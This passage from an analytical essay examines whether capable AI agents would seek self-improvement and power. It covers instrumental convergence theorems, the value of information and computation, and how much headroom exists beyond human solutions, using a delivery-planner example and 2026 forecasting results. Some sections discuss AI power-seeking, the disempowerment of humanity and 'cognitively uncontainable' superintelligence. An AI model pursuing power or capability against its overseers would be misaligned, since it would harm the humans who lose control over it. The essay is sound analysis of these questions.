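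The motor gives the robot slightly fewer places to choose from. If the robot's liking for each place is unrelated to its liking for the neighbouring ones, as in Gallow's model, the motor is slightly less likely than not to be worth fitting. But real agents usually value similar outcomes similarly. The robot would then like the 21 places near the start about equally, while the 19 along the street would differ more, so its favourite is more likely to be among those 19. Gallow's finding of no bias towards enhancement therefore depends heavily on how he draws the desires, and his theorems don't show that enhancement isn't convergent.

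The objection doesn't establish that enhancement is convergent, either. His proofs are correct for the desires he assumes, but they don't show how often greater reach would outweigh greater unpredictability in the real world. Whether enhancement helps also depends on where the agent starts. If we know that the robot's favourite place is three metres to its left, it can walk there. The motor would be a hindrance, because a robot that moves five metres at a time can't stop at three.

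### More power, but only sometimes comparable

Tarsney defends a version of convergence that needs fewer assumptions about what the agent wants. He represents the agent's situation as a finite decision tree that branches at each choice or chance event and ends in outcomes. The agent's utility function is random in the sense that no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that how much the agent likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes the others.

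Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. Tarsney defines one position as giving an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. He proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. The agent loses no options by choosing it and may prefer one of the extra lotteries. If the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction, as more money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose the more powerful position. Tarsney also proves a weaker version for some positions that lead to different outcomes, by matching the outcomes of one with those of the other.

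Tarsney treats cognitive self-improvement as a way to gain information, because a better mind can extract more from the evidence it already has. Free information never removes an option. A planner that hears a free traffic report can still send the van along the route it would have used anyway, so it can't expect to do worse by hearing the report. Gallow finds this sort of result uninteresting. He remarks that any free ability is useful, but so are free birthday candles and a free talent for dancing the Macarena, and that this gives us no reason to expect superintelligent robots to use candles or dance.

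Tarsney replies that the results are also informative about abilities that have drawbacks, because an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept some risk to reach it. How much risk it will accept depends on how well it is already doing. Suppose the delivery planner's utility runs from 0 to 1, and an upgrade would take it to 0.99 if it worked and to 0 if it failed. If the planner is at 0.95 now, it still prefers the upgraded position, but it should accept the upgrade only if the chance of failure is below about 4 percent. At 0.5, it should accept any chance of failure up to about 49 percent.

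Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and then neither position has to be more powerful. Tarsney proves that no better measure of power can avoid this problem. Unless we know more about the agent's goals, no ranking of all possible positions can reliably predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have two positions to choose from. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, while the rest stay at 1/12 each.

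An agent that is happy with every outcome except one disaster prefers the first position, because there it can avoid the disaster for certain, while the second carries at least a 1/12 chance of it. If an agent wants only one of the ten outcomes, it prefers the second position, which raises its chance of getting that outcome from 11 percent to 25 percent. Nobody can tell which position an agent will choose without knowing which kind of agent it is. If the delivery planner is content with most of its results and fears only a few serious failures, it might prefer a better alarm system to greater intelligence.

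Tarsney thinks convergence is most useful for predicting behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Most agents that maximize expected utility would find this tempting. He makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good without such power, and for cases where seeking it has very serious downsides. The first exception could easily apply to an agent that already solves most of its problems, but only if solving them gets it most of what it wants.

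### How much pursuit the risk argument needs

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophic risk requires agents that would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded, not just agents that tend to pursue power. He points out that most people sometimes pursue money, but very few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent could seek it to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

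Tarsney agrees that power needn't come at anyone else's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. But he is more worried than Thorstad by weak tendencies. He thinks even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

Their disagreement is mainly about how bad the outcome would be, which matters less for whether an agent would want to become more capable. The delivery planner could pursue a faster route-finding program without threatening anyone, and Thorstad's criticisms are no reason to think it wouldn't.

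### Can a perfect chooser gain from better reasoning?

Each of these four models assumes an agent that already makes the best choice available to it. Such an agent can gain from vans, energy or traffic reports, because they change what it can do or what it has observed. But it can't gain from becoming better at choosing. The benefit of better choosing is

benefit = EU(best available plan) − EU(plan the agent would otherwise have chosen)

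where EU is expected utility. An optimal agent would have chosen the best available plan anyway, so for that agent the benefit is always zero.

Real agents can't always find the best solution by checking every option. A van with 20 stops can visit them in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, and a computer that checked a billion of these every second would take about 77 years to get through them all. An optimal agent would simply have the shortest route, whereas a real planner has to use shortcuts, which may find a good route quickly but miss the best one. The models leave out this difficulty, which more intelligence could help with.

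Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their assumption effectively makes the agent "more or less omniscient". They write that modeling agents with limited reasoning might reveal new convergent goals, such as acquiring computing power, learning truths that are hard to compute, and becoming more rational.

Tarsney treats better reasoning as new information, which solves only part of the problem. A traffic report gives a route planner facts it hasn't observed, but the shortest route between 20 stops already follows from the map. An agent whose beliefs fully obeyed the laws of probability would be certain of everything that follows from what it knows, so it would learn nothing by thinking longer about the map. A planner that is unsure which route is shortest doesn't meet that standard, so showing that the theorem applies to it would take further work.

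One could also build a model in which the planner decides perfectly whether to upgrade but finds its routes with an imperfect program. Benson-Tilsen and Soares sketch something similar, an agent that can act only once every hundred turns until it obtains certain resources, although they call such devices "somewhat ad hoc". The upgrade would then work like any other tool, and the theorems would apply to it. But whoever built the model would have to specify how much the upgrade improved the routes, so we couldn't learn that from the theorems. If the planner's usual round is 102 kilometres and the shortest possible one is 100, extra intelligence can shorten it by at most two kilometres.

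## What is more capability worth to an agent that already solves most of its problems?

A limit like those two kilometres applies to everything an agent does. Let V(c) be the expected utility that an agent reaches with capability c, and let V* be the most it could reach in the same situation with any amount of capability. An upgrade that takes the agent from c to c′ is worth having only if

V(c′) − V(c) > K

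where K is the value of everything the agent gives up to get the upgrade, including whatever it loses while it waits. V(c′) can't be higher than V*, so no upgrade can gain the agent more than V* − V(c).

This gives a capable agent a quick way to reject some upgrades. Suppose the delivery planner spends £6 a day more on fuel than it would with perfect routes. If better routes would save only fuel, the planner can reject any route-finding program that costs £7 a day to run, without finding out how good the program is. A large gap doesn't by itself justify an upgrade, because the upgrade may close very little of it.

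The inequality does not guarantee that V(c) rises with c, but a theorem comes close to guaranteeing this for one part of capability, the agent's knowledge.

### When free information helps

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent never lowers its expected utility by taking free information before making a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to a neglected 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson and to a note that the philosopher Frank Ramsey never published.

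In Good's proof, an agent has to choose one of several acts and can first make an observation with several possible results. Let f(j, k) be the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the observation gives result k. An agent that doesn't look has to use the same act in every case. An agent that looks can pick the best act for each result, which can't be worse:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

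Suppose the planner can send a van over a bridge or the long way round, and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the bridge is open. The trip is worth 100 if the van gets across, 20 if it finds the bridge closed, and 80 if it goes the long way. Before choosing, the planner can listen to a free and perfectly accurate report on whether the bridge is open.

| | Report: open | Report: closed | Total |
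|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 92 |
| Long way | 0.9 × 80 = 72 | 0.1 × 80 = 8 | 80 |
| Best act for each report | 90 | 8 | 98 |

Without the report, the planner chooses the bridge and expects 92. With it, the planner expects 98, so the report is worth 6. If the bridge were open 99 percent of the time, the report would be worth only 0.6, because the planner would nearly always be right without it.

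The report's value also depends on how bad a wrong guess is. Suppose the van carries vaccines that spoil if it has to turn back, so that finding the bridge closed is worth −1,000. If the bridge were open 99 percent of the time, the planner would still take it, but the report would now be worth 10.8, more than it was worth to the planner that guessed wrong ten times as often.

The report is valuable only because it might change the planner's choice. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, states that the agent strictly gains if it gives some probability to learning something that would make another choice better than its original one.

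True information can do harm in a particular case. In Pettigrew's example, you think sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so you stay in. Then you learn that it isn't raining. Going out now averages 10, so you go out, but it turns out to be windy and you get 6. Without the information, you would have got 8. It would still have been sensible to ask beforehand whether it was raining. One time in three the answer is yes and you stay in for 8, and otherwise you go out for an average of 10, so asking gives you about 9.3 on average, compared with 8 if you don't ask.

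The theorem applies only if the agent maximizes expected utility and revises its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule. What the agent learns must be true and must be one of a set of answers that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. Gathering the information must not affect the outcome. If the planner phones a depot to ask whether a loading bay is free, and the call prompts the staff to give the bay to someone else, the theorem doesn't apply. Bostrom notes that models of this kind also assume that other agents can't see what the agent knows.

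Some philosophers think the theorem can fail even when looking is free. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, uses Timothy Williamson's example of an unmarked clock face. The hand points in one of 60 directions, and a glance tells you where it is only to within one place on either side. If it points at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you conclude that the number is probably even, although it is odd. In the same way, whenever the number is even, the glance makes you think it is probably odd.

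Now someone offers you two bets at 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the number is odd, and the other if it is even. If you don't look, each bet seems worth 50 cents and you buy neither. If you look, the losing bet always seems worth 67 cents, so you buy it and lose 60 cents.

The example works because the possible pieces of evidence overlap and you can't tell exactly which piece you have. If you could, you would work out that the hand is at 53, because only that position gives the evidence "52, 53 or 54". You could object that people always know what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious, and that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on it. The problem seems less serious for software, because a program that stores an exact sensor reading and an accurate model of the sensor has evidence that doesn't overlap in this way.

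The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how likely each outcome is given that the agent chooses it. Pettigrew explains that the result also changes for agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities. Wheeler describes a traditional reply that all such exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. But it's hard to see what that cost would be in the clock example, where the harm comes from what you believe after looking.

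These failures are fairly unusual, and an agent deciding whether to improve itself is much more likely to find that the information isn't free. Ahmed and Salow point out that "free" means without any cost in money, time or opportunity. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that people should have every accountant check their tax return.

### When more thinking is worth the time

Thinking always takes time, so it is never quite free in Good's sense. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out when it is worth doing in their book *Do the Right Thing*. As Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarizes their principles, an agent shouldn't carry out a computation if the time would outweigh the gain, or if the result couldn't make a difference. We can write the value of a computation as

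value = EU(act chosen after computing) − EU(act chosen now) − cost of the time

and the agent should go on computing as long as some further computation has a positive value.

Suppose a loaded van waits while the planner looks for a shorter route, so each minute of searching delays the van by a minute. The first minute of searching saves 7.5 minutes of driving, the second saves 3 minutes, the third 1.2 minutes and the fourth 27 seconds. The planner should stop after three minutes, although it could still find a better route.

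If the planner's computer were twice as fast, it would do the same search in a minute and a half. The fourth step would now take 30 seconds and save 27, so it still wouldn't be worthwhile. The van would take the same route, and the only gain would be the minute and a half it no longer spends waiting. If the planner worked out its routes overnight, while the vans were parked, the faster computer might not help at all.

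The other part of the rule matters most when a choice is already clear. If one route takes about 25 minutes, the only alternative takes about 40, and both estimates are accurate to within five minutes, a more precise calculation can't change the decision, so the planner should send the van.

An agent can't follow this rule perfectly, because working out which computations are worthwhile is itself a computation. *Learning to Select Computations*, a 2018 conference paper, describes optimal selection as computationally intractable and instead uses an estimate that lies between two limits. The lower limit is the value of doing one more computation and then acting, and the upper limit is the value of knowing everything relevant. An agent that relied on the lower limit could stop too soon, because two computations may together change its decision when neither would alone.

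A more intelligent planner might recognize sooner which searches are hopeless, which would help it even if it ended up with the same routes. The formula doesn't show this benefit directly.

### What the last five problems are worth

Suppose each of the 95 kinds of problem the delivery planner already solves is worth 1, for a total of 95. If the other five are also worth 1 each, solving them all raises the total to 100, an increase of about 5 percent. If they are worth 100 each, solving just one raises the total to 195, more than double, and solving all five raises it to 595, more than six times the original.

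The planner solves 95 percent of its problems in both cases, but in the second it gets only 16 percent of the value it could. So we can't use the number of problems an agent has solved to tell how much it has left to gain. That number also depends on how we divide up the work. If we split "ordering the stops on a route" into 50 kinds of problem, one for each district, the planner would solve 144 out of 149 problems without delivering any more parcels.

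Percentages make sense in this example because a total of zero means nothing gets delivered. Utilities in general have no natural zero, so the agent should compare K with the absolute gain, not the percentage gain.

Even the small gain can be worth a long interruption. Suppose the totals above are for one month, the planner will run for 60 months, and an upgrade would stop deliveries for the first. K is then 95. If the upgrade is certain to solve all five problems and each is worth 1, it gains 5 a month for 59 months, or 295, so the planner should accept it. If the upgrade has only a 10 percent chance of working and otherwise changes nothing, the expected gain is 29.5 and the planner should refuse. But if the five problems are worth 100 each, the expected gain at the same 10 percent chance is 2,950 and the planner should accept.

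It isn't obvious which case is more realistic. People work harder on problems that matter more, so they are more likely to have solved an important problem than an equally difficult trivial one. This suggests that the unsolved problems will often be minor. But important problems can be much more difficult. People have excellent ways to tie shoelaces but no cure for most kinds of dementia, even though dementia matters more to them.

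An agent that has good solutions to most problems known from human experience could therefore be in either position. If the remaining problems include dementia, the agent may have a lot to gain, provided its goals give it a reason to care about it.

### Searching for a better solution

An agent can also improve on solutions that are already good. In a simple model, the agent generates solutions at random and keeps the best one. The solutions' quality follows a normal distribution and is measured in standard deviations above the average. The table gives the expected quality of the best solution and the chance that at least one solution reaches a given level.

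| Solutions tried | Expected best | Chance of reaching 2 | Chance of reaching 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 21 percent | 1 in 350,000 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 90 percent | 1 in 35,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | almost certain | 1 in 3,500 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | almost certain | 1 in 350 |

Each row takes ten times as much searching as the one before. The expected best rises by about 1.0, then 0.7, then 0.6, so an agent that values results in proportion to their quality gets less and less for its effort.

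Returns look different if the agent has to reach a particular level. An agent that needs a solution 2 standard deviations above average has a 99 percent chance of finding one in 200 tries, so it has almost nothing to gain from trying more. An agent that needs 5 standard deviations will probably fail even with 10,000 tries, and needs about 2.4 million for an even chance. Its returns hardly diminish in the range of the table, since ten times as many tries give it ten times the chance of success.

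Both agents may have found the same solution, 3.2 standard deviations above average. It completes the first agent's task but achieves nothing yet for the second. For example, a route that gets a donor heart to the hospital an hour too late is useless, even if it is clever by ordinary standards.

More intelligence might produce better candidates as well as more tries. If an upgrade raises the average quality by 1 standard deviation, an agent that tries 1,000 solutions can expect a best of 4.2 on the old scale. Before the upgrade, it would have needed about 50,000 tries to expect that. The upgrade also makes each try about 110 times as likely to reach 5. The agent that needs only 2 can now succeed with about a seventh as many tries, which saves effort but doesn't get it anything it couldn't have had before.

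This model overstates the benefit of a longer search. It uses a normal distribution, which has no maximum, so a longer search can always be expected to find something better. Real problems often have a best possible solution, such as the shortest route through 20 stops.

### Games with a known ceiling

In most fields nobody knows exactly how good the best solution is. Some games are exceptions because researchers have solved them, at one of three levels. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result of perfect play but not necessarily how to achieve it. For example, we know that the first player can win at Hex, but nobody knows the winning strategy for large boards. A game is weakly solved if we also have a strategy that achieves the result from the start of the game, and strongly solved if we know the result from every position that can arise.

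*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proves that perfect play by both sides in checkers, or draughts, leads to a draw, and gives a strategy that never loses. This makes the game weakly solved. Schaeffer's team worked backwards from the end of the game to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also searched forwards from the opening until the relevant lines of play reached those positions. The project began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at once at its peak.

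If an agent's only goal is never to lose at checkers, this strategy fully achieves it. V* − V(c) is zero, so an upgrade that takes any time or resources is a waste. If the agent wants to win as often as possible, it may still have something to gain. Proving the draw didn't require showing how to win after an opponent's mistake, so the strategy might miss wins that a different one would take.

The agent could also get faster. Schaeffer and colleagues stored only the top of the proof because they didn't have the many tens of terabytes needed for all of it. When a game goes beyond the stored part, the program has to redo a search, which takes roughly two minutes. With a bigger disk, the agent would reach the same draw sooner.

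Poker is harder to solve because players can't see each other's cards. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), which extends their 2015 paper in *Science*, describes a solution to two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Their program, Cepheus, improved its strategy by playing against itself for 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers. They call the game "essentially weakly solved" because the strategy is very close to perfect but not exactly perfect.

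Exploitability measures the remaining gap. It is how much less than the value of the game a strategy would get, on average, against the opponent best able to beat it. For Cepheus, this is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the basic unit of stakes). If the big blind is $10, that is about one cent a hand. Someone who played the perfect counter-strategy 12 hours a day for 70 years would play about 61 million hands and still couldn't be confident from the results that Cepheus was imperfect.

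An agent with this strategy has almost nothing left to gain against the opponent best able to beat it, but it could win much more from weaker ones. Hyperborean 2011, an earlier poker program, loses about 8 cents a hand to Cepheus at the same stakes, but would lose about $1.06 a hand to a strategy designed specifically to beat it. Cepheus misses most of that money because it plays the same way against everyone. To win the rest, an agent would have to learn its opponent's weaknesses, and exploiting them might expose weaknesses of its own.

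So even in a solved game, V* depends on what the agent wants and whom it is playing. An agent that has solved a game can guarantee itself the value of the game, or very nearly, against any opponent, but it may not get as much as possible from each one.

Poker also shows that an agent can learn little about how far it is from perfection by comparing itself with others. Bowling and colleagues report that the top programs in an annual competition beat each other only by tiny margins, although some were far more exploitable than others. Judging by results against Cepheus alone, the 2009 version of Hyperborean was better than the 2008 version, but its exploitability rose from 267 to 441 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

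Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest checkers player in history, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. That left him very little to gain against human opponents, but a perfect opponent might have punished mistakes that they missed.

### Where a capable agent could still gain

More capability could help the delivery planner in four ways, and the gap between V(c) and V* may be large for one of them and tiny for the others.

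A more capable planner could find better solutions to the 95 kinds of problem it already solves. Suppose each of these solutions is worth 1 and the best possible one would be worth 1.02. Perfecting all 95 would then gain the planner 1.9, less than it would gain by solving two more problems of ordinary value. How close real solutions are to the best possible ones varies widely between fields.

It could also solve some of the other five problems. This is worth up to 5 in the first version of the example and up to 500 in the second, minus the value of any problems that reasoning can't solve.

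A more capable planner may also find the same solutions using less time, energy or computing power. The value of this depends on what the planner can do with the savings. Saving an hour of computing overnight may be worthless if the computer would only stand idle. Sometimes, though, speed makes a useless solution useful, which in effect solves a new problem. If a van is already waiting at a closed bridge, a planner that takes two hours to find a way round will answer too late, but one that takes two seconds can still help.

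Finally, it could discover problems it didn't know it had. Suppose it counts keeping vaccines cold among the 95, because every dose arrives on time in a refrigerated van. Nobody has noticed that the refrigerators fail for an hour on hot afternoons and that one dose in fifty arrives spoiled. The planner thinks V(c) is higher than it is, so it underestimates how much it could gain. It might turn down an upgrade as too expensive when it would have been well worth the price.

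By the reasoning behind Good's theorem, discovering a problem is useful only if it might change what the planner does, so discovering a fault that nobody can repair gains nothing. The result must also affect the planner's utility. If its utility function counts only whether parcels arrive on time, the spoiled vaccines aren't a problem for the planner, however serious they are for the patients.

The planner can't put a value on a particular problem it has never thought of, but it can estimate how often such problems turn up. If each of its last ten upgrades revealed a problem worth about 3, it has some reason to expect another from the next upgrade. If it has never had an upgrade, it has much less evidence. Its success on 95 out of 100 problems doesn't help, because the people who listed those problems could include only ones they had noticed.

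This uncertainty is a reason to look for hidden problems, but not always a reason to become more intelligent. A £20 thermometer in each van would reveal the spoiled vaccines.

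## How much better than the best human solutions can solutions be?

Headroom is the gap between the best solution available now and the best one possible. An agent that already matches the best human solutions can improve on them only where there is headroom. There is none for an agent that only wants to avoid losing at checkers, but in most fields nobody knows how much there is.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that there can be little room to improve on human performance at a task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that even an unlimited mind would do it badly. The delivery planner can already sort parcels by postcode without mistakes, and no amount of intelligence would let it predict exactly which customers will be out on a Tuesday three months from now.

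### Problems that thinking alone can't solve

In The Technium's *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, and argues that "not much" would happen the next day. Thinkism is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody could find out how cells age just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it, because the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, which can't go faster than the cells' metabolism. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

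Kelly argues against people who expect a superintelligent AI to solve every technical problem almost at once. He agrees that it would speed up science and ask questions no human would ask. His argument is therefore much more about how soon better solutions would arrive than about how good they would eventually be.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly's and that of the people Kelly criticizes. He suggests asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task if everything else stayed the same. A task may be limited by something other than intelligence, just as a delivery firm that has run out of vans gains nothing by hiring more drivers.

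He lists five things that could hold back an intelligent agent. The outside world moves at its own speed, so experiments and conversations take time. Data may be missing. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Human laws and habits rule out some plans, at least for an agent that respects them. Physical laws set limits that no agent can exceed, such as the speed of light.

A simple formula shows how the first of these limits works. Suppose a research project takes ten years, six of them spent waiting for experiments and four spent thinking. An agent that thinks s times as fast will finish in

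6 + 4/s years

If it thinks ten times as fast, it finishes in 6.4 years. If it thinks a million times as fast, it still needs six.

But the formula assumes that the agent runs the same experiments, and a better thinker might not need all of them. If the six years consist of 12 six-month experiments run one after another, and a better thinker could get the same answer from three, the waiting falls to 18 months. Amodei similarly suggests that, in the long run, an AI might invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, or help build the bigger collider sooner. He expects AI to get around many of these limits over time, but not the laws of physics. On the discussion site LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks even this is too cautious, and doubts that anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks can't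 be sped up or avoided.

Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology, even though experiments are slow. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. He also estimates that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. One of his reasons is that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Another is that many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

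The CRISPR example is good evidence that people can overlook a much better solution for decades even when they have most of what they need to find it. It's weaker evidence for the factor of ten. We notice the delay only because we now know that CRISPR works. In the 1980s it was one of many curious facts about bacteria, most of which led nowhere, and a more intelligent biologist would have had to pick it out from the rest.

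In a guide to their work on the website AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also conclude that if many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, it can't remove them by improving its own design. The planner with spoiled vaccines was in this position because it needed a thermometer more than greater intelligence.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

Heninger and Johnson concentrate on chaos because it sometimes lets them prove that a limit exists. In a chaotic system, any small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially. If the uncertainty starts at u, multiplies by g at each step, and makes prediction useless once it reaches U, then the number of steps anyone can predict is

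n = log(U/u) / log(g)

The research group AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk in 12 bounces.

If the disks are about 2.4 centimetres across, someone who knows the ball's position to the nearest millimetre can predict about two bounces. Knowing it to a thousandth of a millimetre lets them predict six, and knowing it to the width of an atom lets them predict 12, so making the measurement 10,000 times as precise adds only six bounces. Nobody can predict many more than 12, because nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the width of an atom.

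Weather is chaotic too. Forecasters can predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days their simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place. Chaotic systems can still have predictable patterns. We know roughly how often it rains in March, even though we can't know whether it will rain on a particular day next March. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence might find more such patterns than we have, although in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably.

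An agent usually wants to bring about an outcome, not just predict it. A reader commenting on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objects that the better you can control what happens, the less you need accurate long-range forecasts. A pinball player doesn't have to predict 12 bounces if they can hit the ball again after three. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do but wouldn't stop it from outsmarting humanity.

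This objection seems right for tasks that let an agent correct itself as it goes. The delivery planner can't predict traffic a month ahead, but it can redirect its vans every few minutes. The objection is less convincing when an agent has to commit to a decision in advance. If the planner chooses a site for a depot that will last 30 years, it can't move the depot each time the city changes.

### Strategies nobody has thought of

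Yudkowsky's view is nearly the opposite of Kelly's. He expects almost any real problem to have strategies that people haven't considered, because most things in the world affect many other things. The Arbital page *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that it has too many strategies, with too little pattern to them, for us to search for all the best ones, and that we can't easily use what we know about how it works to rule out particular results.

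Chess played in a real room is much richer than abstract chess. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game, including annoying the opponent, bribing them with candy, drugging them, and switching the pieces when they aren't looking. By the same reasoning, even real-world noughts and crosses is richer than abstract Go.

A better route can shorten the delivery planner's usual round by at most two kilometres. But the planner's job is to get parcels to people, and it could also put lockers at railway stations, ask neighbours to share a delivery slot, or persuade the city to repair the closed bridge sooner. These plans could save far more than two kilometres, though nobody knows how much more the best one would save.

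According to the Arbital page, we should give at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is "cognitively uncontainable", unless its options are extremely restricted, such as only reporting whether certain mathematical statements have proofs. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, uses this term for an agent whose possible strategies we can't all hold in our minds. A novice playing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over.

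This claim is about what we can foresee, so it is weaker evidence about headroom than it might seem. We may be unable to list all the ways of moving a parcel across a city, and the best of them may still be only slightly better than a van. Yudkowsky's probability is also a precaution, because he is concerned with safety, where it makes sense to assume that a clever agent might find any loophole. But an agent deciding whether an upgrade is worthwhile needs to know how likely it is to find one. Some of the extra strategies would also be worthless to the agent, just as drugging an opponent is worthless to a chess player who wants to play well.

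### Is forecasting already near its limit?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real cognitive tasks. Chess is an exception because it rewards speed, which they think matters little in most areas. In many other areas they expect a high "irreducible error", which is error that no forecaster or planner could avoid because events are partly random, and they think people are already close to that limit. Two of their examples are forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They make the testable prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at either, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

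Irreducible error has a simple form in forecasting. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster gives it q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose the closed bridge has a 70 percent chance of reopening in any week, and the planner says 60 percent. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. Perfect judgment would lower the score only to 0.21, because just the 0.01 comes from the planner's error.

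However, the "true chance" depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose a better forecaster reads the engineers' reports and can tell weeks when the chance is 95 percent from equally common weeks when it is 45 percent. The average chance is still 70 percent, but the expected score falls to about 0.15, because some of the error that looked irreducible came from missing information. So even if people make the best possible use of what they know, they may not be close to the limit for an agent that knows more.

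Scott Alexander discusses where the limit on forecasting accuracy might be in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* Daniel Reeves makes the case for a low limit. He co-wrote a 2010 study of sports results and film takings, which found that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, were only 3 to 6 percent more accurate than simple statistical models. Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched. In the sports data, the markets beat a forecaster who always says 50 percent by 0.04 on the Brier score, while professionals on the forecasting website Metaculus beat such a forecaster by 0.13.

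Alexander also guesses how high AI might score. On his rough scale, the average person scores 0, professional forecasters score 35, the best human team scores 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. If AI improved on the best humans by as much as some earlier advances improved on their predecessors, it would score about 56 to 65. He gives 70 percent odds that AI will far surpass the best people. But his method assumes that an advance of the same size is still possible, which Reeves doubts.

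Metaculus ran the most careful recent comparison of AI and human forecasters. Between January and April 2026, 173 AI forecasting bots competed on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots couldn't see their answers. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for ten top bots.

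On a scale where zero means the teams did equally well, the bots were clearly worse in the second quarter of 2025, scoring −20.03. About a year later they scored −1.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which is too close to tell which team was better. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions in 2026, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. In the individual ranking, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

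Later results favour the bots slightly more. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own questions. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. People had taken the top two places in the spring. While the summer contest was still running, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15 percent chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

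The Cup isn't a strict test. It has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot, and not everyone answers all of them. *AI forecasting in 2026* shows that an ordinary bot in the spring Cup ranked 33rd among 1,130 people, but only 33rd out of 54 among those who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter post by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

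The prediction about forecasting has held so far, though by a much smaller margin than in 2025. AI now matches top forecasters but hasn't clearly passed them. We would expect this either if people were near the limit or if AI were on its way past them. Alexander thinks another year or two should settle which is true.

A forecast can be much more useful than an equally accurate one if it is cheaper and faster. Alexander asked an AI forecaster how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Its estimate of 7 percent took five minutes and cost $8. A human expert estimated 5 to 10 percent, but a team of such experts can take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. The AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much it can read. The Preseen collaborator says an AI can do in half an hour research that would take them a week, but considers its judgment generally worse than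 a person's.

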